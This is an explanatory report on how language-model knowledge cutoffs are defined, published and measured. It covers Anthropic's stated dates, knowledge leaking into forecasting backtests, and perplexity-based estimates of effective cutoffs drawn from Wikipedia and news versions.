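# Knowledge cutoffs of language models: the stated date, the effective date and the date the model assumes

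## What a knowledge cutoff is, and the dates it is confused with

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a language model's knowledge ends. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a fixed collection of text. A model has information about events after the collection closed only if someone supplies it later. Developers usually publish one cutoff date for each model, but this is only a rough guide because the model's knowledge of different subjects ends at different times. When asked about its own cutoff, a model often gives a different date from the published one. It also answers as if the present were a particular date, usually well before the day someone reads the answer.

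### How a model learns, and why it then stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. After "In 1960 there", "was" is likely and "will" is unlikely. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after phrases like this, five verb forms ("was", "were", "is", "are" and "will") together received over 90% of the probability in each of 13 models, averaged over the years 1950 to 2050. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

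The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are numbers, often billions of them. Pretraining sets most of their values. The developer runs a very large body of text, now often trillions of tokens, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and may respond to a question with more questions.

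Post-training teaches the base model to answer. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example conversations, and later steps adjust the weights towards answers that people prefer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that the pretraining text, the instructions and the preferences all contain knowledge from a particular time. A model can therefore learn a few newer facts in post-training, in addition to the much larger and older body of knowledge it already has.

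After that, the weights stay as they are. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wikipedia receives an edit about every two seconds and that retraining a large model costs too much to keep pace with sources like that. Training an existing model further on new text is cheaper but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new material damages what the model had already learned. According to Pęzik and colleagues, major updates are rare for both reasons.

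A language model has no internal clock. It computes its output from its weights and the text it is given, and neither changes as time passes. The training text contains many dates, but they come from different years, and Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues note in *Set the Clock* (2024) that web text generally reaches the model without an explicit marker of when it was written. For example, a sentence beginning "the current champion is" could come from any season.

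If a model gives today's date correctly, the date was almost always in the text it received. It is usually in the system prompt, which the operator of a service places before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has given the current date as an example of what these prompts provide in its own apps. According to the same page, updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model. Software that uses the API may have to supply a date itself, or the date may be added automatically. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested GPT-5.5 through a reseller and found that it had the current date in all seven of their checks. They concluded that the questions they had thought were date-free were not. Several other models they reached through the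 same reseller did not have the date.

Web search is the other way to give a model newer information. The software runs a query and adds the results to the text the model reads before answering. This doesn't change the model's weights, and it helps only when a search takes place and finds the right page. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognize that a question depends on time. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly and without search, whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for intervention, which doesn't look like a request for news. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no doubt, although that level had become the EU's limit in February 2024.

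### Six dates

The *training data end date* is the date of the newest material in the training data, whether or not the developer publishes that date. A few late documents can set it, so it is weak evidence of how well the model learned about the final months.

The *stated cutoff* is the date a developer publishes as the end of a model's knowledge or of its training data. These are different things, and some developers publish both. Anthropic puts the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data at July 2025 but calls the model's knowledge "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a training-data cutoff describes what went into the model but doesn't establish what the model retained.

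An *effective cutoff* applies to a particular resource or subject. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it as the date of the version of a resource that aligns most closely with the model. In their example, a person asks for tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but has effectively learned the 2022 tax code. A single model has many effective cutoffs, perhaps one for tax law and another for football, because its training data are not equally recent for every subject, as Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains for general readers. The term is most useful for texts with successive versions, such as statutes and encyclopedia articles. Researchers find the date by comparing how familiar the model is with each version. Because the best match is not always clear, Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a spread over time.

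The *self-reported cutoff* is the date a model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. The model generates this date token by token, like any other answer, without access to a record of its own training. Unless post-training or the system prompt has supplied the right date, there is no particular reason to expect the answer to be correct.

The *assumed date* is the date the model treats as the present when it answers. One can ask the model for it directly, or infer it by finding the year at which the model switches from completing "In [year] there" with "was" to completing it with "is" or "will". In the post-trained models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, both methods gave a result within one year of the end of the post-training data.

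The *real date* is the day someone asks the question. It is the only one of the six that changes after the model is finished, so the gap between it and each of the others grows for as long as the model is in use.

Research papers use these terms less consistently than this report does. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective training cutoff" for the latest date represented in the training data, which this report calls the training data end date. Some people also treat a model's release date as its cutoff. If anyone can download a model's weights, its training data can't extend past the release date, but it may end much earlier. The release date is a less reliable limit for a model available only through an API.

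### One invented model, one invented law

The table lists the six dates from earliest to latest for Tern, an invented model. The dates are invented too, and a real model's could fall in a different order.

| When | Which date | How one would find it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Self-reported cutoff | Ask Tern where its knowledge ends |
| December 2023 | Effective cutoff for tax law | Test Tern on older and newer versions of the statutes |
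| December 2024 | Stated cutoff | Read the developer's documentation |
| January 2025 | Assumed date | Ask Tern for today's date without giving it any clue |
| March 2025 | Training data end date | Inspect the training data, if the developer allows it |
| October 2026 | Real date | Look at a calendar |

Suppose a country requires shops to register for sales tax once their yearly sales pass 50,000, and parliament raises the threshold to 60,000. In October 2026, a shop owner asks Tern for the threshold, with web search off and no date in the system prompt. Tern's answer depends on when the law changed.

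If the change came in July 2023, the new figure is in the version of tax law that Tern matches best, so Tern will probably answer 60,000, even though its stated cutoff is three months before the change. But suppose the same act gave shops three years to install a new kind of till, and the owner asks how much time is left. Tern counts from January 2025 and answers that eighteen months remain, although the deadline passed three months ago.

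If the threshold changed in August 2024, the change falls inside the training data and four months before the stated cutoff. Tern will probably still answer 50,000, because most of what it learned about the threshold comes from years of pages that give that figure. Anyone who has read the documentation would expect the right answer. The newer figure may still be in the weights, and a question that begins "As of October 2024" might bring it out.

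If the change came in February 2026, eleven months after the newest text in the training data, Tern answers 50,000 again, and rewording the question won't produce 60,000 except by a lucky guess. The owner needs a web search or a newer model. The boundary is a little less sharp for real laws, because parliaments debate and pass them before they take effect. Vietnam adopted new provincial boundaries on June 12, 2025, and they took effect on July 1. Phan and Nguyen remark that a model whose data end between those dates may have learned of the change but not its details.

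### Three kinds of failure

The shop owner sees the same wrong number whether the law changed in August 2024 or in February 2026, but the two errors have different causes and need different fixes. The rest of this report uses three labels to distinguish the cases.

A *missing fact* is absent from the training data, either because it is newer than the data or because the data happened not to include it. A *buried fact* is in the training data, and the model can sometimes produce it, but the model usually answers with an older fact that is no longer true. In a *misdated present*, the model has the right fact but assumes a date earlier than the actual one, so it makes mistakes about what is still to come, what has expired, or how long ago something happened.

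The Vietnamese reform makes it possible to tell a missing fact from a buried one. It cut 63 provinces to 34 on a single day, and official tables give the right answers. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province an old address now belongs to, in three forms: plainly, with "as of" a month after the reform, and with the reform named. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question named the reform. At least 20 models passed. For 14 of those 20, the new map was a buried fact. They gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions, but adding just a date brought back the right answers, in the best case for every question. Nearly all the smaller models that the researchers ran on their own machines gave the new province at most 5% of the time in all three forms.

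That last result is consistent with a missing fact but doesn't prove it, because when a model fails under every wording, the fact may have been in its training data but not retained. This is a real possibility for small models. Pęzik and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models on news questions from before the point where each model's knowledge fell off. The small 4B model scored only 0.36 out of 2, while the 27B model scored 1.11. The label also applies to one fact at a time. In the Vietnamese test, GPT-6 named the new province without a hint for all 29 provinces that had been absorbed into differently named ones. When asked for the new ward, the smallest unit of local government, it was right only 40% of the time, even when the question named the reform.

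Buried facts can also lie across a whole body of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, whose pretraining data ran to September 2022, on questions whose answers change every year or so, and its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Nor does telling a model the date reliably fix the problem. When Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of 80 test addresses. (These were single runs, with the models set to answer without working through the question first.)

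The tone of an answer doesn't help sort these cases, because, as Elbadry and colleagues stress, models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. The researchers also distinguish outdated answers from invented ones, either of which a model may give when it lacks the current fact. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, a version of Llama 2 with data up to September 2022 named Wolf, the former governor, instead of Shapiro. That answer was once true, so it can at least be dated. Asked who coaches the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the model invented an answer, naming Bilić, who does not appear in the researchers' list of the club's coaches.

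It is not always clear whether a fact is missing from a model's training data or buried in it. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, inaugurated on January 20, 2025. He explains that without that line the model would deny it, because of its cutoff date combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic lists both the Opus and the Sonnet versions of Claude 4.6 as trained on data up to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so the fact was more likely buried than missing.

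## The cutoff that developers state

Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The training data ends in August 2025, but Anthropic considers the models' knowledge most reliable up to May 2025. A developer could reasonably call either date the cutoff, and which one a reader needs depends on the purpose. The earlier date is more useful to someone asking about tax law, because the models' answers about later changes are doubtful. A researcher testing whether a model can predict events has to be sure that it hasn't already learned about them, and even the later date may be too early for that.

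### Anthropic's two dates

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, it published a table listing a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. The training data therefore include six months of text that Anthropic does not claim the model learned well. Anthropic's definition of the earlier date includes no test or threshold for "reliable", so readers can't work out how much worse the model does on events from April 2025 than on events from January. Measuring that difference requires an outside test, such as the dated news questions of Pęzik and colleagues.

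The reliable date can also change after release. In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the knowledge of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025 on its Transparency Hub, a site that summarizes how it trains and tests its models. The public web text in their training data ended in the same month. Later that summer, Anthropic's *Models overview* had a single row for the end of the training data, which gave March 2025 for both models. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a footnote with two dates, one month apart. In the table for Sonnet 4.5, the reliable date for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was January 2025, and Anthropic (2026) now gives that date on the Transparency Hub as well.

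The models had not changed. Both tables use the same identifier for Sonnet 4, which ends in 20250514, and Anthropic says that models with the same snapshot date do not change. Anthropic gives no reason for the revision in the new table. It probably used the end of the training data for both purposes at first. Someone who checked the Hub in June 2025 would have trusted Sonnet 4 on events from February 2025, which fall after the date Anthropic now gives.

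Even within one company, "knowledge cutoff" can mean either date. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Sonnet 4.5, but its help page for users, which says "each model has a knowledge cutoff", gives July 2025. A user who finds only the help page will probably trust the model too much about events between those dates.

The training date is also ambiguous. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives July 2025 as the end of that model's training data, but the company's Transparency Hub gives February as the end of its public web text. For Opus 4.5, the documentation gives August 2025 and the Hub gives May. All these dates can be correct, because Anthropic also trains on material from other companies and paid contractors, data from users who have agreed to it, and text it generates itself. If the last few months of the data consist mostly of such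 material, the models may have learned little about the news of those months. Anthropic doesn't confirm this, and for Sonnet 4.5 both dates are in July.

For newer models, the two dates coincide. Both are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released that April. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both. The newer models may learn the last months of their data about as well as the earlier months, or Anthropic may have stopped distinguishing the two dates; the published dates fit either explanation.

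Anthropic's current *Models overview* gives only one date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the reliable and training dates, but on October 2, 2026 the Hub listed neither for any of the four. June 2026 is probably the reliable date, because an earlier version of the overview's comparison table, on the page for Haiku 4.5, gives that model's reliable date, February 2025, under "Knowledge cutoff". Haiku 4.5's training data ends five months later.

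### From cutoff to release

A model's knowledge is already some months old when the developer releases the model. The table combines dates for some of Anthropic's models from the company's documentation, Transparency Hub and help page. The last column shows the number of calendar months from the reliable date to release. A dash means that neither the overview nor the Hub gives a separate training date.

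| Model | Released | Reliable knowledge to | Training data to | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 3 |
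| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 (probably) | – | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 (probably) | – | 4 |

The gap between cutoff and release has been shorter since April 2026 than it was the winter before, but it hasn't shrunk steadily. It was four months, by the revised cutoff date, for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. Newer models also don't always have newer knowledge. Opus 4.6 came out more than two months after Opus 4.5 with the same two cutoffs.

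The gap between a model's cutoff and the present keeps growing after release. Anthropic says it will not retire Opus 4.6 before February 5, 2027, when the model's reliable knowledge will be 21 months old. A recent version of Anthropic's help page lists both Claude Opus 3, with training data to August 2023, and Fable 5, whose data are more than two years newer.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that OpenAI's documentation gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a gap of ten months. They note that some developers, such as Mistral, state no explicit cutoff. They also warn that a stated date may cover only the pretraining data and not what the model learned afterwards.

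### Knowledge from after the stated cutoff

Paleka and colleagues are interested in stated cutoffs because researchers often rely on them when testing language models as forecasters. The cleanest test is to ask a model about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest instead, in which they ask the model about events between a past date and the present and score the answers immediately. They often use the stated cutoff as the past date, assuming that the model knows nothing about later events.

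If the assumption is wrong, the test measures memory as well as forecasting skill. Suppose a model can correctly forecast the answers to 60% of yes-or-no questions, and a backtest contains 100 of them. If the model has already learned the answers to 20, it gets those right plus 60% of the other 80, or 48, for a score of 68. The score alone doesn't show that eight of those points come from memory. An equally skilled model with older training data would score about 60 and look like a worse forecaster.

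Anthropic gives two dates for Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who took the earlier one, January 2025, as the boundary would treat six months of events covered by the training data as unknown to the model. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. A stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing about those events.

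The researchers' main example is GPT-4o. It gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowing of anything from November onwards. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again. This time GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15, a meeting that was announced only on November 8.

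GPT-4o may still have been guessing. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that in October 2023 the press was discussing a possible visit, and that the model could have picked November 15 as the most likely date. The example therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o had learned anything from after its cutoff, but it does show that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the information, because one line in the system prompt changed the answer while the weights stayed the same.

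Information from after the cutoff can reach a model in several ways. One is through post-training, which may use records of which answers users prefer. Paleka and colleagues mention that developers may collect these records after the pretraining text, and that the records can reveal a little about later events. Another is through the system prompt. The same paper cites a report that the Claude app's prompt, when the model's cutoff was November 2024, already contained the line about Trump's inauguration that Willison noticed in a later version, and also mentioned "semiconductor export restrictions 2025". A backtest run through that app would have given the model some of the answers.

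Even the current date can reveal an answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher puts this question to a model in 2025, and the model can identify both the year and that it is taking a backtest, it can infer that the answer is "no" without any information about her death. The researcher must already have the answer, and "yes" could not be settled until 2026.

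Web search is especially difficult to control, because limiting results to a past period doesn't reliably exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October. Websites often update a page without changing its publication date, and comments or sidebars on an old page can contain new material.

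The release date is a safer boundary for the weights than the stated cutoff, provided that the developer doesn't change them after release. According to Paleka and colleagues, the vast majority of developers leave the weights of each version unchanged. European disclosure rules may make the release date easier to document. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a field for the date the model entered the EU market.

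Researchers still have to check which version they are testing. Anthropic's 2025 documentation listed shorter aliases alongside the dated names of its models. When a newer snapshot appeared, Anthropic redirected the alias to it, typically within a week. A test that used an alias could therefore run on a model released after the events in question. A system prompt or a search can also give a model information from after its release date. Turning off search and calling the model through the API removes most of that risk, but Phan and Nguyen's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests checking even then.

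Using the release date leaves fewer events to ask about. For Opus 4.6, it excludes the months between August 2025, when the training data end, and the model's release in February 2026, although the model probably learned nothing about most of that period. Paleka and colleagues suggest starting a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise. But they also observed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates, so this compromise might soon be no different from using the release date. It offers no advantage for Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, less than three months after its May 2026 cutoff.

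## Measuring the effective cutoff from old and new versions of the same text

The answer that the shop owner from the first section gets depends on which version of the tax law the model learned best, and neither the stated cutoff nor the release date identifies that version. Cheng and colleagues developed a way to find it without access to the training data. They run successive monthly versions of the same document through the model and look for the one it predicts most easily. Averaged over many documents, the month of that version is the model's effective cutoff for a whole resource, such as Wikipedia.

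### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The software runs the text through the model and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) )

Here P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token k given all the tokens before it, and the sum is over every token in the text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model assigned them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms average −ln 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

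A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. If a model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, its perplexity equals the size of the vocabulary (*N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, 2017).

Researchers normally avoid measuring perplexity on text from the training data. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, warns that the result would be extremely low, possibly close to 1 if the model is powerful enough to memorize long passages. Cheng and colleagues use this effect to estimate the effective cutoff. If a model's perplexity is lower on the 2019 version of a page than on the 2023 version, its training data probably contained more text like the 2019 version.

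### From monthly versions to a date

Wikipedia suits this method because it keeps the old versions of its pages. Cheng and colleagues chose 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages, including the one on Liverpool, and left out topics that had no page in 2016. They downloaded each page as it stood once a month from April 2016 to April 2023. That makes 85 versions of each page, or about 425,000 texts. For each model, they then took four steps:

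1. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, they dropped the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. This removes oddities, such as a page that for one month only redirected readers to another page.
3. They rescaled the monthly averages so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Raw perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable, because the models differ in their data and training.
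4. They took the month with the value 0 as the effective cutoff.

Suppose someone wants to find Tern's effective cutoff for tax law, Tern being the invented model from the first section. They collect the text of 40 statutes as it stood in each of five months. Dropping the top and bottom 2.5% removes one statute at each end, and the table shows the averages for the other 38.

| Version of the statutes | Average perplexity | Relative perplexity |
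|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| November 2023 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| December 2023 | 8.0 | 0 |
| January 2024 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| February 2024 | 8.5 | 1 |

The value for October is (8.4 − 8.0) ÷ (8.5 − 8.0) = 0.8. The value is lowest for December 2023, so that month is Tern's effective cutoff for tax law. November's value is almost as low, though, and a slightly different choice of statutes could have made it the lowest.

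The rescaling also hides how large the differences are, so a chart of relative perplexity shows which month has the lowest perplexity but not by how much. If the averages had been 8.04, 8.01, 8.00, 8.02 and 8.05, the last column would be the same, although Tern would predict all five versions almost equally well.

### Wikipedia results by training set

Cheng and colleagues published their results in 2024. They focused on models with public or well-described training data so that they could compare each result with that data.

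The method gave the expected date for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets. One of these is a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which the Pile includes three times to give it more weight. The perplexity of GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three model families trained only on the Pile, drops noticeably around March 2020.

Later models learned from much more of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages published in dated releases called dumps. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, used five dumps from 2019 to 2023 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it best matches the Wikipedia of mid-2019. Ai2's first OLMo model also had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its best match is from early 2020. The table gives the main results. For RedPajama, OLMo and Falcon RW, van Adrichem and colleagues later read the months in the last column off the 2024 charts.

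| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Common Crawl data to | Wikipedia version matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | 2020 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| Falcon RW | None | February 2023 | January 2020 |

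Falcon RW's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still matches one period of Wikipedia better than others because many other websites copy Wikipedia's text. Falcon, a related model whose training data also included parts of the Pile, has a similar curve. Both curves stay low from late 2019 to early 2021, so the measurement doesn't justify a date as precise as "January 2020".

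LLaMA, RedPajama and OLMo also all used C4, a filtered version of a single Common Crawl dump from April 2019. C4 makes up only a small part of their training data, but Cheng and colleagues think it pulled the effective cutoffs towards its own date.

Some versions of a page may have low perplexity for reasons unrelated to the training data, perhaps because an editor tidied the opening and made it easier to predict. The researchers therefore searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for copies of their Wikipedia pages. For each page, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and kept those that differed from some version of the page by less than about 20% of their characters. They assigned each copy to the month of the version it resembled most. In general, the months with the most copies also had the lowest perplexity. For RedPajama, both measures pointed to mid-2019. The next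 section explains why old copies outnumber new ones.

The result also holds across model sizes and for much smaller sets of pages. Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models of 460 million to 12 billion parameters and LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion. The smaller models had bumpier curves, but within each family the minimum stayed at the same date. When the number of pages was reduced from 5,000 to 100, the effective cutoffs of RedPajama, LLaMA and OLMo remained consistent with the full results. At 50 pages, the trends became less reliable. The method may therefore also work on a small body of law or a set of medical guidelines, though the researchers didn't test either.

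### News articles

Wikipedia's editors keep revising the same pages, but newspapers rarely change an article after publishing it. To see whether this difference matters, Cheng and colleagues took *New York Times* articles from Common Crawl, 500 published in each month from January 2016 to July 2020, and measured perplexity on the first 256 tokens of each. They stopped in 2020 because Common Crawl had removed the newspaper's articles from recent dumps over copyright concerns. The removal also ruled out every model with later web data, leaving only LLaMA and the models trained on the Pile.

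For every model tested, perplexity rose on news from early 2020, when the last Common Crawl dump in the Pile was made. The effective cutoff for news therefore matched the stated end of the data.

The two resources give different results because a news article is published once, while a Wikipedia page exists in dozens of versions that share most of their wording. Perplexity on each month's news stays fairly low as long as the training data include that month's articles or other coverage of the same events, and it rises for later months, so the news curve shows where the data end. For a Wikipedia page, the training data may include many versions, and perplexity is lowest on the version that the data resemble most, which can be years older than the newest one.

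Tax codes are probably more like Wikipedia, because parliaments amend them and old versions stay online. A model's effective cutoff for law may therefore be much earlier than its stated cutoff, even if the stated cutoff is accurate for news.

The 2024 evidence for this contrast is limited because only LLaMA could show both patterns in one model. The news test left out RedPajama, OLMo and Falcon RW, which have some of the longest lags on Wikipedia, and the Pile models it included have no lag on Wikipedia.

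Newer research supports the news half of the contrast. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date on which Common Crawl collected them, so a model with a 2015 cutoff could still learn from a page written in the 1990s. When they measured perplexity on dated news headlines, the trend reversed at each model's cutoff. The researchers had set the cutoffs themselves, so this is a useful control, but it tests the method only to the nearest year and on models with just 1.3 billion parameters.

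*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a similar break in larger models without using perplexity. It asked models for the probabilities of outcomes in forecasting questions and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.25. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff of January 2025.

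The later questions were hardly any harder for human forecasters, who scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on those from after. Most likely, the models had already learned many of the earlier outcomes. Knowledge of events thus seems to drop sharply near the cutoff in recent commercial models too, but this test doesn't show which version of an encyclopedia or a law they match.

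### The same measurement on newer models

Developers might have fixed the Wikipedia lag since 2024. In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues reported a replication on five newer base models, all with training data up to December 2023. They rebuilt the set of Wikipedia pages and measured perplexity with the code Cheng and colleagues published.

The lag was still there, with the best-matching Wikipedia dating from about three to just over five years before the end of the training data. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B best matched the Wikipedia of May 2019, and Llama 3.2 1B that of November 2020. The best match for OLMo 2 was October 2018 for the 1B model and September 2018 for the 7B model.

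The original page set ends in April 2023, so the method can't return a later date. For a model with data to December 2023, the measured cutoff will therefore be at least eight months before the end of its data. If the effective cutoff were much later than measured and the page set ended too early to show it, perplexity should have kept falling until the last month available, but in all five models it reached its minimum at least two years before that.

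Newer training data don't guarantee a newer effective cutoff. OLMo 2 7B has later data than the first OLMo but matches a version of Wikipedia about a year and a half older than the one the first OLMo matches. Upgrading may therefore not have provided more recent encyclopedia knowledge, at least before post-training.

The eighteen-month difference between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B is harder to explain, because both models' data end in December 2023 and Cheng and colleagues had found that model size doesn't affect where the minimum falls. The two models' data may differ in other ways, or their curves may be nearly flat over those years, so that a small bump could change which month is lowest. Either way, these dates are better evidence of a lag of several years than of its exact length.

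Van Adrichem and colleagues combined these five dates with eight that they took from the 2024 charts. On average, the perplexity estimates were 2.71 years from the end of the training data, compared with about ten months for the researchers' own estimate from verb tense, which a later section covers. This comparison is a fair test of how well perplexity finds the end of the training data, but a weaker test of how well it measures an effective cutoff, which is a different quantity. The paper puts the end of the data for the five models trained on the Pile at September 2020, so it counts the estimate of March 2020 as six months off. But the Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, so the estimate was right for Wikipedia.

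Some of the dates behind the average are also problematic. Three of the Pile models in the comparison are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data (with repeated documents removed). The paper gives them a minimum of March 2020, but Cheng and colleagues had found that date for standard Pythia and an earlier one for the deduplicated version. The two papers also give different end dates for some of the same models. The 2024 paper has RedPajama's web data ending in January 2023 and OLMo's in June 2023, while the 2026 paper puts the end of RedPajama's training data in June and OLMo's in February or March. These discrepancies are too small to explain lags of three to five years, but they show that even an open model's cutoff can be hard to determine.

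### Models the method can't test

To compute perplexity, researchers need the probability the model gave to each token in the text, even when that probability is low. The full Wikipedia test needs up to about 218 million such probabilities for each model. Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute them, but getting them is usually impractical for a model available only through an API. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial APIs give probabilities only for a few of the most likely tokens, while others give none.

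Researchers could estimate a missing probability by asking the model to continue the same text many times and counting how often the token appears, but an unlikely token might require thousands of attempts. To test models such as Claude, they therefore generally score the models' answers to dated questions instead, as Pęzik and colleagues do.

Cheng and colleagues tested three models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Llama 2 and Mistral matched much earlier versions of Wikipedia than their release dates would suggest, while Google's Gemma matched the version from roughly 2021. The researchers put these results in an appendix and called them speculation because they couldn't check them against the training data. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, made the same point to Ai2 in 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, which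 gives some independent support to the result for that model.

### Familiar wording and known facts

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the wording of a page, but a user usually wants to know whether the model has learned a particular fact. A revision can reword much of a page without changing any facts, or update an important fact by changing only a few words.

Suppose a town elects a new mayor, and an editor updates the town's Wikipedia page. The mayor's name takes up two of the first 512 tokens. If the model gives each of these tokens a tenth of the probability it gave the corresponding token of the old name, and everything else stays the same, the perplexity of the 512 tokens rises by less than 1%. If another editor rephrases a sentence about the town's history, and the probability of twenty tokens falls to a tenth, the perplexity rises by about 9%, although no fact has changed.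 The model may also have learned the new mayor's name from local news and still have the lowest perplexity on the old page.

Averaging over thousands of pages helps, because the effects of rephrasing individual pages partly cancel out, but the average still doesn't test whether the model knows the facts. The test also covers only the first 512 tokens of each page, and the facts that matter may come later.

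*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) found that rephrasing the same idea in a scientific abstract changed its perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which is somewhat reassuring. However, those abstracts came from after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized their wording. Exact wording probably matters more for Wikipedia pages, which a model may have been trained on many times. Half a standard deviation could also be large compared with the difference in perplexity between two monthly versions of one page.

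Low perplexity does not always mean that a model has memorized a text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that perplexity predicted memorization well for rare passages but poorly for passages with many duplicates in the training data. Popular Wikipedia pages have many copies, so it is safer to read the perplexity minimum as the period whose wording the model predicts best than as proof that the model can recite that month's version.

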